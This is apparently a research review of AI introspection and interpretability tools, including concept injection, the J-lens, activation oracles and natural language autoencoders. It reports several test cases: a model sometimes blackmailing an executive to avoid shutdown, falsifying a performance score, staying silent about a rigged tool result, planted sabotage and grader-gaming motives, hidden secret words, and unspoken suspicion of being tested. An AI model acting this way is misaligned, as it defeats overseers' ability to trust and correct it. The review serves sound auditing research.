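Self-report is hard to test by asking, because the result depends so much on the prompt. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues vaguely asked whether some concept seemed especially salient, the model was right 68% to 84% of the time, where 50% is chance, and it did best when they padded the prompt with meaningless filler. On a larger Llama model, a document meant to help lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A tester who tried one prompt on one model could easily have concluded that the ability was strong or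 that it didn't exist.

The internal signal is hard to interpret. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their concept readings may show only that the injected pattern persisted, not that the model recognised it as an injection. Some of their control questions also complicate the result. The model's answers barely changed on factual questions with clear answers, but on questions it often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they shifted towards yes by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, they shifted more than its answers to the questions about introspection.

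Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also didn't establish why the signal fades. Training may have taught the model to deny such abilities, and gates like those in Gemma are a plausible mechanism, but the team didn't look for them in Qwen. Whatever the cause, a "no" from this model was poor evidence that there was nothing to report. If other denials work the same way, training a model to be honest may not be enough, because the model loses some of the information before it answers.

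### What a model can and can't report

In July 2026 Anthropic published research on which internal states a model can put into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It improves on the logit lens, which treats the remaining layers as if they did nothing. Gurnee and colleagues instead measured how a small change at each layer affects the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts:

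word scores = final conversion step applied to (average effect × activations at this layer)

The averaging picks out words that the model is ready to say if the occasion arises, not only the word it is about to say. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a pattern of activations that makes that token more likely. Only about 25 of these patterns are strongly active at any moment. The J-space is the part of the activations that a small set of these patterns can reproduce, and it accounts for at most a tenth of the variation.

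Gurnee and colleagues chose these patterns because they affect what a model says, so the more informative test was whether other representations of the same concept affect it equally. The researchers built concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each into a part inside the J-space, with only 6–7% of the variation, and a part outside it, with the rest. Then they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced its choice with another, for example soccer with rugby, and counted how often the new choice reached the model's top five answers.

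| What the researchers swapped | New choice in the top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens patterns themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept vector inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part of the concept vector outside the J-space | 5% |

The swaps were scaled to the same size, so the small part wasn't getting a bigger push. When the concept was also blocked from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the 5% fell to zero. Similarly, in a version of Lindsey's injected-thought test, the part of the vector inside the J-space produced correct reports nearly as often as the J-lens patterns did, while the rest produced few, even at several times the strength.

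The test also suggested where confabulated thoughts come from. When Gurnee and colleagues injected no thought but made the model begin its reply by claiming to detect one, its most likely guess was "elephant". The J-lens showed that this word was already active while the model was reading the question. The model was apparently reporting something in its J-space, though the researchers had not injected it.

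States outside the J-space can also affect behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been using another representation of the language, which the edit had not changed.

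An experiment on line lengths makes the problem for self-report clearer. A model continuing a text with lines of a fixed width has to track how long the lines are. Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the J-space while the model did this, and an edit that changed any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When they asked the model how long the lines were, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model correctly answered 46. The same edit changed that answer to 65.

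So the question brought something into the J-space that hadn't been there when the model was just writing. The answer "46" was true and drew on an internal state, but not the one that had determined the line breaks. The same may be true in the addition example, if the model can report the numbers it works with but can't access the method that combines them. Either way, a correct answer to a question about a model's state doesn't show that the model was using that state before anyone asked.

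Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to look for things that models weren't saying. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that the words "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. The model never blackmailed the executive in this test, but it sometimes did when the researchers switched off the patterns linked to suspecting a test. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score instead of improving the system, and "manipulation" was active as it typed the numbers. A model with a planted tendency to sabotage code had "secretly" and "fraud" active even on ordinary requests.

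The J-lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its developers expect it to miss part of what a model can report. They also don't know what determines which concepts enter the J-space. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, has replicated some of the findings on an open model.

The audits are only limited evidence against self-report. "Fake" and "manipulation" are in the J-space, so they are the kind of thing the model could have reported, and an honest model might have done so if the researchers had asked. In that case, the J-lens would have been useful because the researchers didn't have to trust the model, but it wouldn't have found anything they couldn't have learned by asking. But even a model that is trying to be honest has little information about its states outside the J-space.

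## The case that the two are becoming one field

Researchers spent hours working out how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and the model's own account of how it did so was wrong. People who think the two fields are merging argue that researchers should train models on explanations like the researchers' own, so that models learn to give them when asked. Choosing between self-report and interpretability would then make little sense, because models would be interpreting their own computation.

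### From outside explainers to self-explaining models

Li makes the fullest case for this view, using ChatGPT as an analogy. ChatGPT's main technologies were years old when it came out, and Li credits its general-purpose chat window with bringing them to the public. Interpretability tools have also become more powerful, but they still need experts and answer a limited set of questions, mostly about models much smaller than the ones companies deploy. Li suggests making the model itself the interface. For example, a doctor could ask a diagnostic model why it suggested acid reflux, and developers would have trained the model to give answers that match its internal processing.

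Li compares methods by how well they scale and how faithful they are. Reverse-engineering is faithful but slow. Reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer is quick, but nothing guarantees that this reasoning produced the answer. Trained explainers fall in between, and Li ranks them by how similar they are to the model they explain. Sparse autoencoders are the least similar because their design is completely different. Activation explainers that start as copies of the model are more similar, and the most similar explainer is the model itself.

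Li argues that moving towards models that explain themselves should make training more efficient, because an outside explainer must learn to translate another model's activations, while a model can already use its own. It should also make explainers more general, since a model that can reason and has learned several kinds of self-description might combine them to answer a question nobody trained it on. And if everything stayed in one chat window, the doctor would not need a second system that might contradict the first.

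The efficiency claim is partly true by definition. Li counts a model as introspective only if it has privileged access, so an introspective method can't do worse than an outsider with the same resources. Experiments still have to show which explanations, if any, meet the definition. The generality claim has less support, and Li lists transfer from one kind of explanation to another as an open problem.

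Li also wants to run the training in reverse. Developers could train the diagnostic model to state that it ignores users' suggestions, in the hope that it will then ignore them. This might eventually produce models that are easier to explain because they behave as they describe themselves.

Good training data is hard to get, though. Explanations can go out of date as the model trains on them, a problem Blandfort and Pawar ran into. Many examples are also too easy. Anyone can guess that "Paris" matters more than "the" in "Paris is the capital of", so a model can get this right without using any information about its own internals.

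Li does not expect self-explanation ever to account fully for a model's mechanisms, and thinks mechanism-level tools will remain important for supervising and evaluating self-explanation. So the view that the two fields are merging is not a reason to stop funding those tools.

### Where the right answers come from

Researchers have built several kinds of explainer, and the biggest difference between them is what they learn from.

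| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Source of the training answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on interpretability experiments | An internal feature, or a prompt and a proposed change | A description of the feature, or a prediction of the change's effect | Interpretability procedures run on the target model |
| Vector-label adapters | One vector, in place of a word | A short description | Existing feature labels, or the topics of the prompts behind the vectors |
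| Activation oracles | Activations and a question | An answer | The text that produced the activations |
| Natural language autoencoders | One activation | A few short paragraphs | Summaries written by Claude at first, then no answers at all |

Training on interpretability experiments depends most directly on earlier work, because someone had to find and label the features before a model could learn the labels. Adapters also depend on it when they learn from labelled features. Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders need access to a model's activations but no earlier findings about what those activations mean. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tried adding feature labels to the training data in *Activation Oracles*, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity.

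### Learning from interpretability experiments

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* covers three kinds of explanation. The main one is describing features that a sparse autoencoder has found in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. A good description of a feature that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" would be "city names". The researchers gave a copy of Llama the feature's direction in place of a word and trained it to produce the description listed for that feature in a public database.

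A description's score depended on how well another model could use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each word of a text. Predictions from the trained copy's descriptions had a correlation of 0.45 with the real responses, compared with 0.36 for untrained Llama's descriptions and 0.43 for the database labels. The trained copy's descriptions were therefore slightly better than the labels it had learned from. Training also took little data. With 0.8% of the features, the copy reached 71% of its final score on a related measure.

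The second task was to predict the result of activation patching, in which researchers replace some of a model's activations with ones from a different prompt. They might run "Paris is the capital of", insert activations from "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The open model Qwen3-8B's predictions exactly matched its own results 5% of the time before training and 64% afterwards. However, a version that was never given the inserted activation still reached 60%, so most of the improvement must have come from learning what such experiments usually do to a given prompt.

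In the third task, models answered multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and predicted what they would have answered without it. The researchers chose questions so that removing the hint changed the answer about half the time. Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 0.4% of cases. Training raised the share of its predictions that were exactly right from 30% to 63%, but Llama's share fell from 21% to 18%. Researchers can find the correct answers for this task just by rerunning the model without the hint, so they don't need to examine its internals.

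The paper also reports that a model generally explains itself better than other models explain it, which bears on privileged access. "Itself" is slightly loose, because the researchers trained a separate copy of the model to explain the fixed original, and training may have changed how the copy behaves. If a company released the copy, the released model would be one trained to describe the original rather than itself.

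The adapters avoid this problem by leaving the model alone. Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, put a vector into a prompt in place of a word and ask the model what it means. An untrained model's answers depend erratically on how large the vector is. For one feature, Llama's suggestions included "a small hill or mound of earth" and a formal meeting. The simplest adapter rescales the vector and adds a fixed list of numbers:

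vector the model reads = a × original vector + b

Training the adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama means adjusting 4,097 numbers and leaving the model frozen. With a slightly larger adapter, the model described the "small hill" feature as representing event listeners and callback functions in code. The existing label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet". Pepper and colleagues tested both by having a model write text to match each description. Text written from the adapter's descriptions activated the feature 98–100% of the time, compared with 2% for text written from the label.

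The researchers picked that example because it was striking. Across features in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, the adapter's descriptions scored 70%, while the labels it was trained on scored 50%, or 60% when the researchers also tried paraphrases of them. Each label is noisy, but the adapter learns from tens of thousands of them, so it can be more accurate than the labels, much as a line fitted to scattered points can be more accurate than the individual points.

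In principle, a lab that has already labelled its features could train such an adapter with little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model. But about 85% of the improvement in training came from b, which is the same for every vector. On its own, b produces generic descriptions. Much of the training therefore teaches the adapter what a description should look like.

Pepper and colleagues also used the method to look for unspoken reasoning. When Llama completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", it may have thought of Plato without mentioning him. They tried every layer and word in 500 such questions, and the missing name turned up at least once in 91% of them, compared with 56% without the adapter. But in the questions where both methods worked, only about 4% of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, so an auditor who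 didn't know to look for Plato would have had to pick him out from the other 96%. Pepper and colleagues recommend using self-interpretation alongside other safety methods, not in place of them.

### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle takes activations from one or more words and any question a researcher types. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples. In some, the target model was told to act like a pirate, for example, and the oracle had to describe the target model's tone from the activations. In others, the oracle had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or give the words just before or after the activation. The right answer was always available from the text or the instructions.

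The tests were much further from ordinary text. One used models fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. It matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks.

In the fourth task, the target had received a coded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, but a form of asking worked best, which was to have the target finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues also found that simple prompting worked well for spotting when a model was making things up. A clever prompt may do as well as reading a model's activations if the aim is to get a particular fact out of it.

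The oracle will also usually give an answer even when it has no basis for one, because nobody trained it to express uncertainty. And it won't reveal things that researchers don't think to ask about.

### Turning an activation into words and back

Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations without being asked a question. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a team at Anthropic starts with three copies of a model. One copy, the target, stays fixed. The second, the verbaliser, learns to turn the target's activations into descriptions, and the third, the reconstructor, learns to turn those descriptions back into activations. If a reconstructed activation is close to the original, the description must have preserved much of the original's information.

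Without preparation, a verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model reading them would be thinking about. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. Claude's summaries are guesses based on the text, and the researchers acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

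1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token.
2. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and estimates the activation.
4. The training procedure compares the estimate with the original and makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to close estimates.
5. It also adjusts the reconstructor so that its next estimate from such a description would be closer.

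Progress is measured against a simple baseline, which is to guess the average activation every time:

score = 1 − average squared error of the reconstructions ÷ average squared error of the baseline

If the baseline's error is 10 and the autoencoder's is 3, the score is 0.7. With Claude's summaries alone, the score was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

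This score does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. The verbaliser and reconstructor could in theory develop a private code, and in some early runs that did not start from readable summaries, the text became garbled while the score rose. The researchers therefore start from such summaries and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from them. They also tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

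### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian well before the reply began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It's hard to see what they could have asked an activation oracle to find the problem.

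In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and circuit analysis supported this. References to deception appeared only when the model wrote the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

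The most important use was to find out whether the model suspected a test without mentioning it. In a blackmail test like the one Claude Sonnet 4.5 took, Opus declined to blackmail and did not mention a test, but one description of its activations read "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports similar signs of suspicion in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

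No one can directly observe whether Claude suspects it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of this suspicion changed when it should. It was higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they added a steering vector for being tested and fell when they subtracted the vector. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it and never raised it.

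These checks support the comparison between tests and real use better than they support the percentages. The researchers looked at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if the description of any of them mentioned a test, so checking more tokens could have raised the percentages but not lowered them. In the blackmail test, the method found suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, apparently because the sample often missed the relevant passage.

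The researchers could also have asked Claude afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. But Claude might then infer from the whole transcript that it was, even if it hadn't noticed at the time, much as the model gave a number it hadn't been using when asked about line lengths. It might also lie. The verbaliser receives only one activation at a time, so it has less to reason from, and its training rewards it only for preserving information.

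In a separate test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive to exploit its graders' biases, like the one in Anthropic's circuit research. The motive showed up as dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor had to identify it without seeing the training data. The auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with an autoencoder and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. The choice of layer mattered a lot, since autoencoders trained on a later layer picked up some of the habits but not the motive.

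In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried a related approach on models that hide a secret word. They had an autoencoder describe how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and recovered the word for most of the models. Shenoy and colleagues use self-report to tackle the same problem. They train an add-on that makes fine-tuned models state what they have learned.

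Autoencoders take a lot of compute to use because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Running it on every token of a transcript becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens, and the transcripts in Anthropic's audits are often longer. A probe takes almost no compute to run, so a lab that already knows what it is looking for would usually do better to train one.

### Explainers can make things up too

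An activation explainer may confabulate about activations just as a chatbot does about its reasons. It may also work out from the activations what the prompt was, and then answer from the prompt. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

One study began with tests that earlier researchers had used to show that explainers work, such as naming a country's currency from a model's activations. An explainer trained for this was right 64% of the time on average, and so was Llama when given only the text of the prompt and the question. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then answered the questions from that reconstruction, with similar results on most of them. Good performance on such tests therefore doesn't show that an explainer has found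 anything a reader of the prompt would miss.

They then invented people, trained a model on their biographies, and gave the explainer activations from prompts about them. When the facts matched what someone might guess from the names, the explainer identified the country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and when they made up the countries as well, it fell to zero.

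The most damaging result came from reversing the set-up, so that the explainer had information about the invented people and the target did not. A faithful explainer would have had nothing to report, but this one gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were at most ten foods to choose from, but the explainer seems to have been reporting its own information as the target's.

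Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts and their more broadly trained oracles. On open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14%, and on Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. They point out that the target models may not have stored the facts in an easily readable form. These models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The secret words also count against the objection, because they never appeared in the prompts. So oracles can find some information that isn't in the input, but a user can't tell from an answer whether the oracle has done so.

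Anthropic's summary of the oracle research describes a subtler error, in which an oracle reports its own inference as the model's belief. A model's activations may contain several clues that a user is Irish without containing that conclusion. An oracle trained to guess where people are from could combine the clues and report that the model thinks the user is Irish.

Autoencoders remove one source of error, because there is no question to suggest an answer. But their descriptions still contain fabricated details. One description of Claude's work on a rhyme about a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Such fabrications are common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training even as the reconstructions improved.

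Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often right than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one did, but only on average, so the effect is weak evidence about any particular claim. They found these patterns in claims about the prompt, which they could check, and can only hope that the patterns also hold for claims about what the model was thinking.

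Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object to the score. They argue that a description can identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence for this from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

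Better tests are still at an early stage. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges separately whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and grounded in it. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026) describes a test in which a tool breaks and Qwen invents the record it was supposed to look up. The test checks whether the descriptions contain phrases such as "mock license records". The results varied so much between random seeds that the researchers did not use the test to compare versions of the method.

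A more direct check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of Claude's plan to end the rhyme with "rabbit", replaced the rabbit with a mouse, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. They added the difference between the two to Claude's activations, and about half the time Claude ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another experiment, Claude had learned from its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers when a user asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, though the edit mentioned no particular number. These results are good evidence that the descriptions captured something Claude was using.

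But the check works by intervening on activations, which is a standard interpretability technique. In the Opus 4.6 audit, researchers likewise used circuit analysis and a search of the training data to confirm what the descriptions had suggested. Natural language autoencoders can learn without earlier interpretability results, but nobody has yet found a way to trust their output without checking it with other tools.

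## Do injected-concept tests show that ordinary self-reports can be trusted?

Concept injection is one of the cleanest checks on a self-report that interpretability now offers, so much depends on the finding that Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named an injected word in one trial in five. But a pass means little unless the model passed by drawing on its own state. In the year since Lindsey first ran the experiment, other researchers have looked for ways a model could pass without doing so, and have found several in open models.

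### A push towards "yes"

An injected vector disturbs everything the model computes afterwards, and one side effect might be to make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey checked for this in Claude with questions whose answer is obviously no, and found no increase. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tried similar questions on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Instead of counting answers, they measured how far the injection moved the model's scores for the two words:

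shift towards yes = (yes score − no score) with the injection − (yes score − no score) without it

A model that noticed the injection would show a large shift when asked about an injected thought and almost none when asked whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were nearly identical (correlation 0.999), so a "yes" from this model gave no information about whether it had noticed anything. *Introspection or entropy?* makes a similar comparison and concludes that open models fail two of Lindsey's criteria.

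Hahami and colleagues suggest that larger models may not have this problem. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested very large open Qwen and Llama models, with 235 and 405 billion parameters, and found little bias on blunt questions with obvious answers. They then used the language of the experiment to ask Qwen whether another model had received an injected thought, whether the researcher had given it the feeling of having hands, and whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

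At many layers, Qwen claimed that the other model had received a thought as often as it claimed to have received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald focused on the other layers, but even there, under a strong injection, Qwen reported the feeling of hands 29% of the time and agreed about the cow 16.3% of the time. So the bias can be specific to talk of injected thoughts, and a question about breathing underwater would not detect it. Lederman and Mahowald still think there is a real effect, because at those layers Qwen said yes to its own injection more often than to any of the decoys. That's reasonable, though they chose the layers partly because one of the decoys got fewer yes answers there.

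A better answer to the objection is to ask a question that can't be answered with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed models several sentences, injected a vector while the model processed one of them, and asked which one. At the best layer and strength, an 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A model with 1 billion parameters did no better than guessing. The larger model evidently had information about where the injection was, even though its answers to the yes-or-no question were worthless.

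However, the 88% gives too favorable a picture. With ten sentences, and averaged over all the layers and strengths tested, the same-sized Llama was right 16.8% of the time, against 10% for guessing. Hahami and colleagues also trained the smallest model on this task, which raised its average from 9.6% to 60.6%. They report that the gains carried over to an untrained task, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Average accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing gets 50%. At the best setting it rose from 49.9% to 100%, so something did transfer, but this is weak grounds for trusting the model on other subjects.

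### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counts a trial as a success only if the model both reports detecting a thought and names it, but takes no position on whether the same process produces both responses. Lederman and Mahowald argue that different processes do. They injected 821 concepts into their two models. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported detecting a thought in 3.6% to 53.9% of its usable replies, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%.

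A model with a partial view of an injected "bread" might guess "cake" or "flour". Qwen guessed "apple". Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", and "apple" was also Llama's favourite, at 21.3%. The rest of the wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant things too, whatever the researchers had injected. When told simply to name a word, Qwen picks "apple" with 97% probability, so it may be falling back on a default. (That can't be the whole story, since Llama almost never picks "apple" when told to name a word.)

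In a second experiment, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's "Ok.", which acknowledges the instructions, with the injected concept's name, such as "Bread." This hint raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. Neither model claimed an injection when the word appeared without one, so they weren't just reacting to odd text in their own replies. In a third experiment, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Detection held up, but naming fell sharply.

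Their explanation is that the model notices a disturbance and has to say something about it, and the vector, which is still active, makes it more likely to say "bread". A correct answer would then come more from this effect than from recognising the concept. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer some evidence against this. They removed the vector before asking and could still partly recover which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this design doesn't separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it. The dispute is unresolved, but the signal is fairly weak either way.

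A self-report that indicates something is wrong, but not what, could still be useful. An auditor could use it to choose which of ten thousand conversations to look at, but would then need some other way to find out what was going on in them. Self-reports of this kind would therefore make interpretability more valuable.

### Tampering or a strange prompt?

Singh and colleagues asked what triggers a model's report that a concept was injected. In Lindsey's design, every trial is either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd here" are true on exactly the same trials. A high score therefore can't show which of the two the model has detected.

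Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call "gaslight". The prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with bread and that everything it wants to say relates to bread, but the researchers don't alter its activations. They then ran the test in two versions. In one, the model could only answer that it had received an injected thought or that nothing had happened. In the other, it could also answer that someone had manipulated the text.

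Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B did well on the ordinary part of the first version, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled gaslight trials as injections. The first version gave them no better option for those trials, so the second version, which adds one, is the fairer test. On that version, Llama performed near chance and leaned heavily towards reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma3-27B, in which Macar and colleagues traced their circuit of evidence carriers and gates, also largely passed the first version and failed the second. Even a real and well-understood circuit can therefore feed a report that doesn't distinguish an injected thought from pressure in the prompt.

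A model told that it is obsessed with bread is presumably thinking about bread, so if it reports such a thought, it is right about the state but wrong about its source. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could make this mistake. They argue that passing Lindsey's test isn't enough to show introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it, and they expect that training could teach models to tell the two cases apart.

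The failure matters most to anyone who wants a model to report tampering. In ordinary use nobody is tampering, and a user who asks about a loan decision doesn't much care whether the model can rule tampering out. But another problem does affect ordinary use. If the model is detecting oddness, it will be worst at reporting states that are normal for it, such as a goal that it acquired in training and that is always active.

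### The right answer by the wrong route

As Hahami and colleagues note, Morris and Plunkett's worry about causal bypassing applies to injections as well as to fine-tuning. The test assumes the first of these paths, but the second would earn the same score:

- injection → internal state → report
- injection → report

Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large. The rule would catch injections reliably, and its output would depend causally on the activations, yet few people would call it introspection. Singh and colleagues want evidence of a separate process that represents something about the model's own state, and they think researchers will have to look inside the model to find it.

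In a September 2026 study, Zou and colleagues did examine the models' internals. They gave three small models a list of ten labelled words and either injected a vector at one of the words or injected nothing. The model had to answer with a single label or "none", and the researchers scored only the first token so that the model couldn't pick up clues from its own reply. They then searched for the attention heads responsible (the parts of each layer that separately move information between tokens).

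Zou and colleagues found that 32 "gate" attention heads in the middle layers affect whether the model reports a position at all, while one or two "router" heads in a later layer affect which position it reports. To test whether the model translates an injection directly into an answer, they reset the gate heads to their normal outputs while feeding the router heads outputs from a run with an injection. If the location were enough to produce the answer, the model should have kept naming positions.

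| Share of trials | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection, correct position named | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Injection, model answers "none" | 38% | 25% | 24% |
| The same, gates reset but location supplied | 76% | 54% | 74% |
| No injection, model names a position anyway | 11% | 37% | 12% |

Supplying the location mostly failed to bring the reports back, so some gate between the injection and the answer determines whether the model reports. This is good evidence against the simplest bypass. It doesn't fully meet Singh and colleagues' criterion, because the gate could be a more elaborate version of the rule that fires when activations get too large. Zou and colleagues describe their evidence on this criterion as indirect.

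They also define introspection differently from Singh and colleagues. In their view, a model that detects an internal anomaly is introspecting as long as its report meets Lindsey's criteria, so anomaly detection is not an objection. The part of the disagreement that matters to an auditor is which anomalies a model detects, and Zou and colleagues have something new on that question.

The models reported a position no more often when random vectors of the same size were injected than when nothing was, so the mechanism doesn't simply detect the size of a disturbance. Disturbances from words that the models located well and words they located badly differed in size by a factor of 1.2 at most on the main measure. The gate heads' alignment with the disturbance differed more. A large change in a direction that the gate heads don't read can go unreported.

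This fits poorly with an alarm that ignores content, but the comparison somewhat favored the concepts. Zou and colleagues chose their 300 concepts by searching each model's vocabulary for the words that worked best, but did not search the random vectors this way. They also injected large vectors, three to six times as long as the activations they were added to, at the model's first layers. The results also depended on labelling. With the digits in shuffled order, Llama named a position on about 87% of prompts with no injection.

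### A year of mixed results

Shiller's *LLM Introspection* (December 2026) reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller describes the results as "fairly messy". Other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it but doesn't settle the matter. Models may also deny having mental states because of how they understand themselves as AIs, so a "no" may reflect that self-image more than a failure to detect anything.

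Shiller assumes that we shouldn't expect today's training to produce introspection by default. That seems fair for models trained to predict human text, but Shiller's conclusion partly depends on it. Someone who already thought introspection was likely could conclude from the same messy results that the ability exists and the tests are poor.

Outside researchers also can't run these tests on the models most likely to introspect. Only Anthropic can add vectors to Claude's activations, so Singh and colleagues had to use open models. Their results imply that either Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, is substantially more introspective than the Claude models Lindsey tested, or Lindsey's test measures something other than introspection. Shiller concludes that researchers with special access have to show that their models are different. An obvious start would be to run the gaslight trials and the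 decoy questions on Claude, which would require no new methods.

### How much one report is worth

Suppose all these objections fail, and Claude reports some important state exactly as well as it reports injected words. It would detect the state 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials. Its warnings would be rare, but they would seem to deserve attention.

But 100 trials are not many. The chance of seeing no false alarms in n trials, if the true rate is f, is:

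(1 − f)ⁿ

A model that raises a false alarm 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 trials. Suppose an auditor asks such a model about the state in 10,000 conversations, and the state is present in 100 of them. The model reports it in 20 of those 100.

| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Chance that a report is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 67% |
| 1% | 99 | 17% |
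| 3% | 297 | 6% |

All four rows are compatible with what Lindsey observed. The difference between them hardly shows in the experiment because half of the trials contained an injection, and at that frequency even the model in the bottom row would be right 87% of the time. The difference becomes a problem when looking for something rare.

The 3% false-alarm rate is a pessimistic bound, and Claude's real rate may well be much lower. But results from smaller models show that the bottom row is plausible. Zou and colleagues' Gemma named some position in 76% of trials with an injection and 12% of those without, so if injections occurred 1% of the time, its reports would also be right about 6% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false alarms either, but they ran only 30 clean trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, too few to rule out false-alarm rates of about 10% and 6%, respectively. To show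 that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 clean trials with no false alarms. Such a test is cheap to run, and it's strange that nobody has made it standard.

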